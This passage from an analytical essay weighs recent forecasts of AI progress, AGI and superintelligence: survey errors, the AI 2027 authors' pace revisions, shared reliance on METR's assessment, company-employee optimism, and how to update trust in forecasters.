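The median forecast about mathematics in that survey was wrong by about 28 years, even though more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences took part. Todd did little better, giving AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Williams mentions that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025.

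Some of these forecasts don't fit a simple extrapolation of past progress. The expert panel's median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2030, which implies a sharp slowdown. The best horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, so it needed to double about 2.4 times. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, that would take only until September 2027.

*AI 2027* made the opposite mistake, predicting slightly faster progress than has occurred. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and in July they raised this to about 75%. In the scenario, a rapid takeoff begins in early 2027 and leads to superintelligence by the end of that year. At 65% of the pace, they calculate, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The same arithmetic with 75% gives roughly August 2027 to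 late 2028. They graded their own forecast, but they list its errors, including that AI contributed less to research in 2025 than they predicted.

Optimistic forecasts do worse under the stricter scoring in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which marks prominent public predictions as hits or misses. By September, four of the five predictions it had settled were misses. They included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and a prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code that year. The site selects the most prominent claims, which are probably not the most careful ones. It also gives a prediction that comes true six months late the same score as one that never comes true, which is why it seems to contradict Todd.

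These results justify some distrust of forecasts that assume AI progress is about to slow down. They are much weaker evidence about which date for AGI or superintelligence is right. Most of the forecasts that proved too slow were about benchmarks, mathematics and revenue. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as well as people who expected it later, so predicting next year's test scores evidently doesn't require being right about AGI.

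Correcting every new forecast for an old error would also be a mistake. Todd says that in early 2025 he did not know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and that his predictions improved once he assumed it would. Forecasters who have already made this correction may now overestimate the pace of progress, especially if progress slows in areas where a computer cannot check the answer.

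### Evidence that forecasters share

Patel announced an earlier date three days after Lifland and colleagues did. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate sources. Lifland and colleagues name METR's assessment as their biggest single source, and Patel uses it early in his essay as evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. Patel also thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of the essay.

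The AI Futures Project built its original model around METR's time horizons, so its earlier dates also depended on one organisation's measurements. The five methods in the November update are less independent than they appear, because three of them start from what Anthropic or its staff report about their own work, and the full model is filtered to match METR's figure. If AI caused very little of Anthropic's acceleration, several of these dates would move later.

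Mowshowitz thinks many people reacted to METR's assessment too strongly and too late, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing fast internal progress for months. He asks what else anyone expected METR to find. That is a fair criticism of people who had ignored the companies. But a company's account of its own progress is weaker evidence than an outside team's, so it was reasonable for people to change their views further when METR broadly confirmed what the companies had said.

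### Company interests and selection

People who work at AI companies expect much faster progress than other people. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic's staff and 39% of American adults said AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

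Anthropic staff may know more, since they use unreleased models and see the research. They also gain financially if others believe their products will soon be extraordinary. People who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to apply to Anthropic, so many staff may have held these views before they saw any internal evidence. The survey results don't show how much each of these explanations matters. Asking new employees on their first day and again a year later would help, because only a change in their answers could come from what they had seen at work.

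Erdil works at Google DeepMind and is among the more sceptical people in this debate, so employment does not determine anyone's forecast. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board, but he spoke as a private citizen and called for companies to pause some of their research, which would hardly serve OpenAI's commercial interests. Members of the AI Futures Project became famous for a scenario set in 2027 and want governments and companies to slow down, so an early date supports both their reputation and their policy. This does not show that they are wrong, and they published later dates in 2025 when their model produced them.

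Selection also affects surveys of independent experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that they may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. This bias should make their forecasts too early, yet the same kind of researcher forecast dates for mathematics that were decades too late. Expertise in building AI doesn't seem to make people much better at predicting it, and it is hard to tell in advance whether their forecasts will be too early or too late.

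### When a forecast counts as separate evidence

A forecast adds evidence of its own if the forecaster knows something others do not, or has repeatedly drawn better conclusions from the same facts. Kokotajlo has some record of drawing better conclusions. Williams notes that in 2021, when most experts expected far less, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario of AI's progress up to 2026 that has held up surprisingly well. This is a reason to take his view of AI's abilities seriously, but a weaker reason to trust him about an intelligence explosion, because no forecast of one has been tested yet.

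Otherwise, the November forecasts mostly convert METR's measurements into dates. This is useful because it shows what would follow if the measurements were right and the trends continued. But anyone who already expects an earlier date because of METR's figures would be counting the same evidence twice if they moved the date again because Lifland and colleagues moved theirs. The expert panel and Metaculus forecasts avoid this double counting because they came before the assessment, which also makes them out of date.

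There is especially little forecasting of superintelligence itself. The expert panel was asked only about AGI, and the Metaculus question drew a few hundred people. Neither a SAR nor TED-AI has to be a superintelligence. Most of the recent dates for superintelligence therefore combine a date for automated research with a judgement about how quickly superintelligence would follow, and no measurement yet bears directly on that judgement.

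The coming year will test the first part. Suppose someone trusts two forecasters equally, and the first gives a SAR a 55% chance of arriving in 2027 while the second gives it 10%. If none arrives, the second deserves twice as much trust as the first, having given that outcome a 90% chance rather than 45%. If one does arrive, the first deserves five and a half times as much trust as the second. Outsiders can make this comparison only if a company that builds a SAR tells them.
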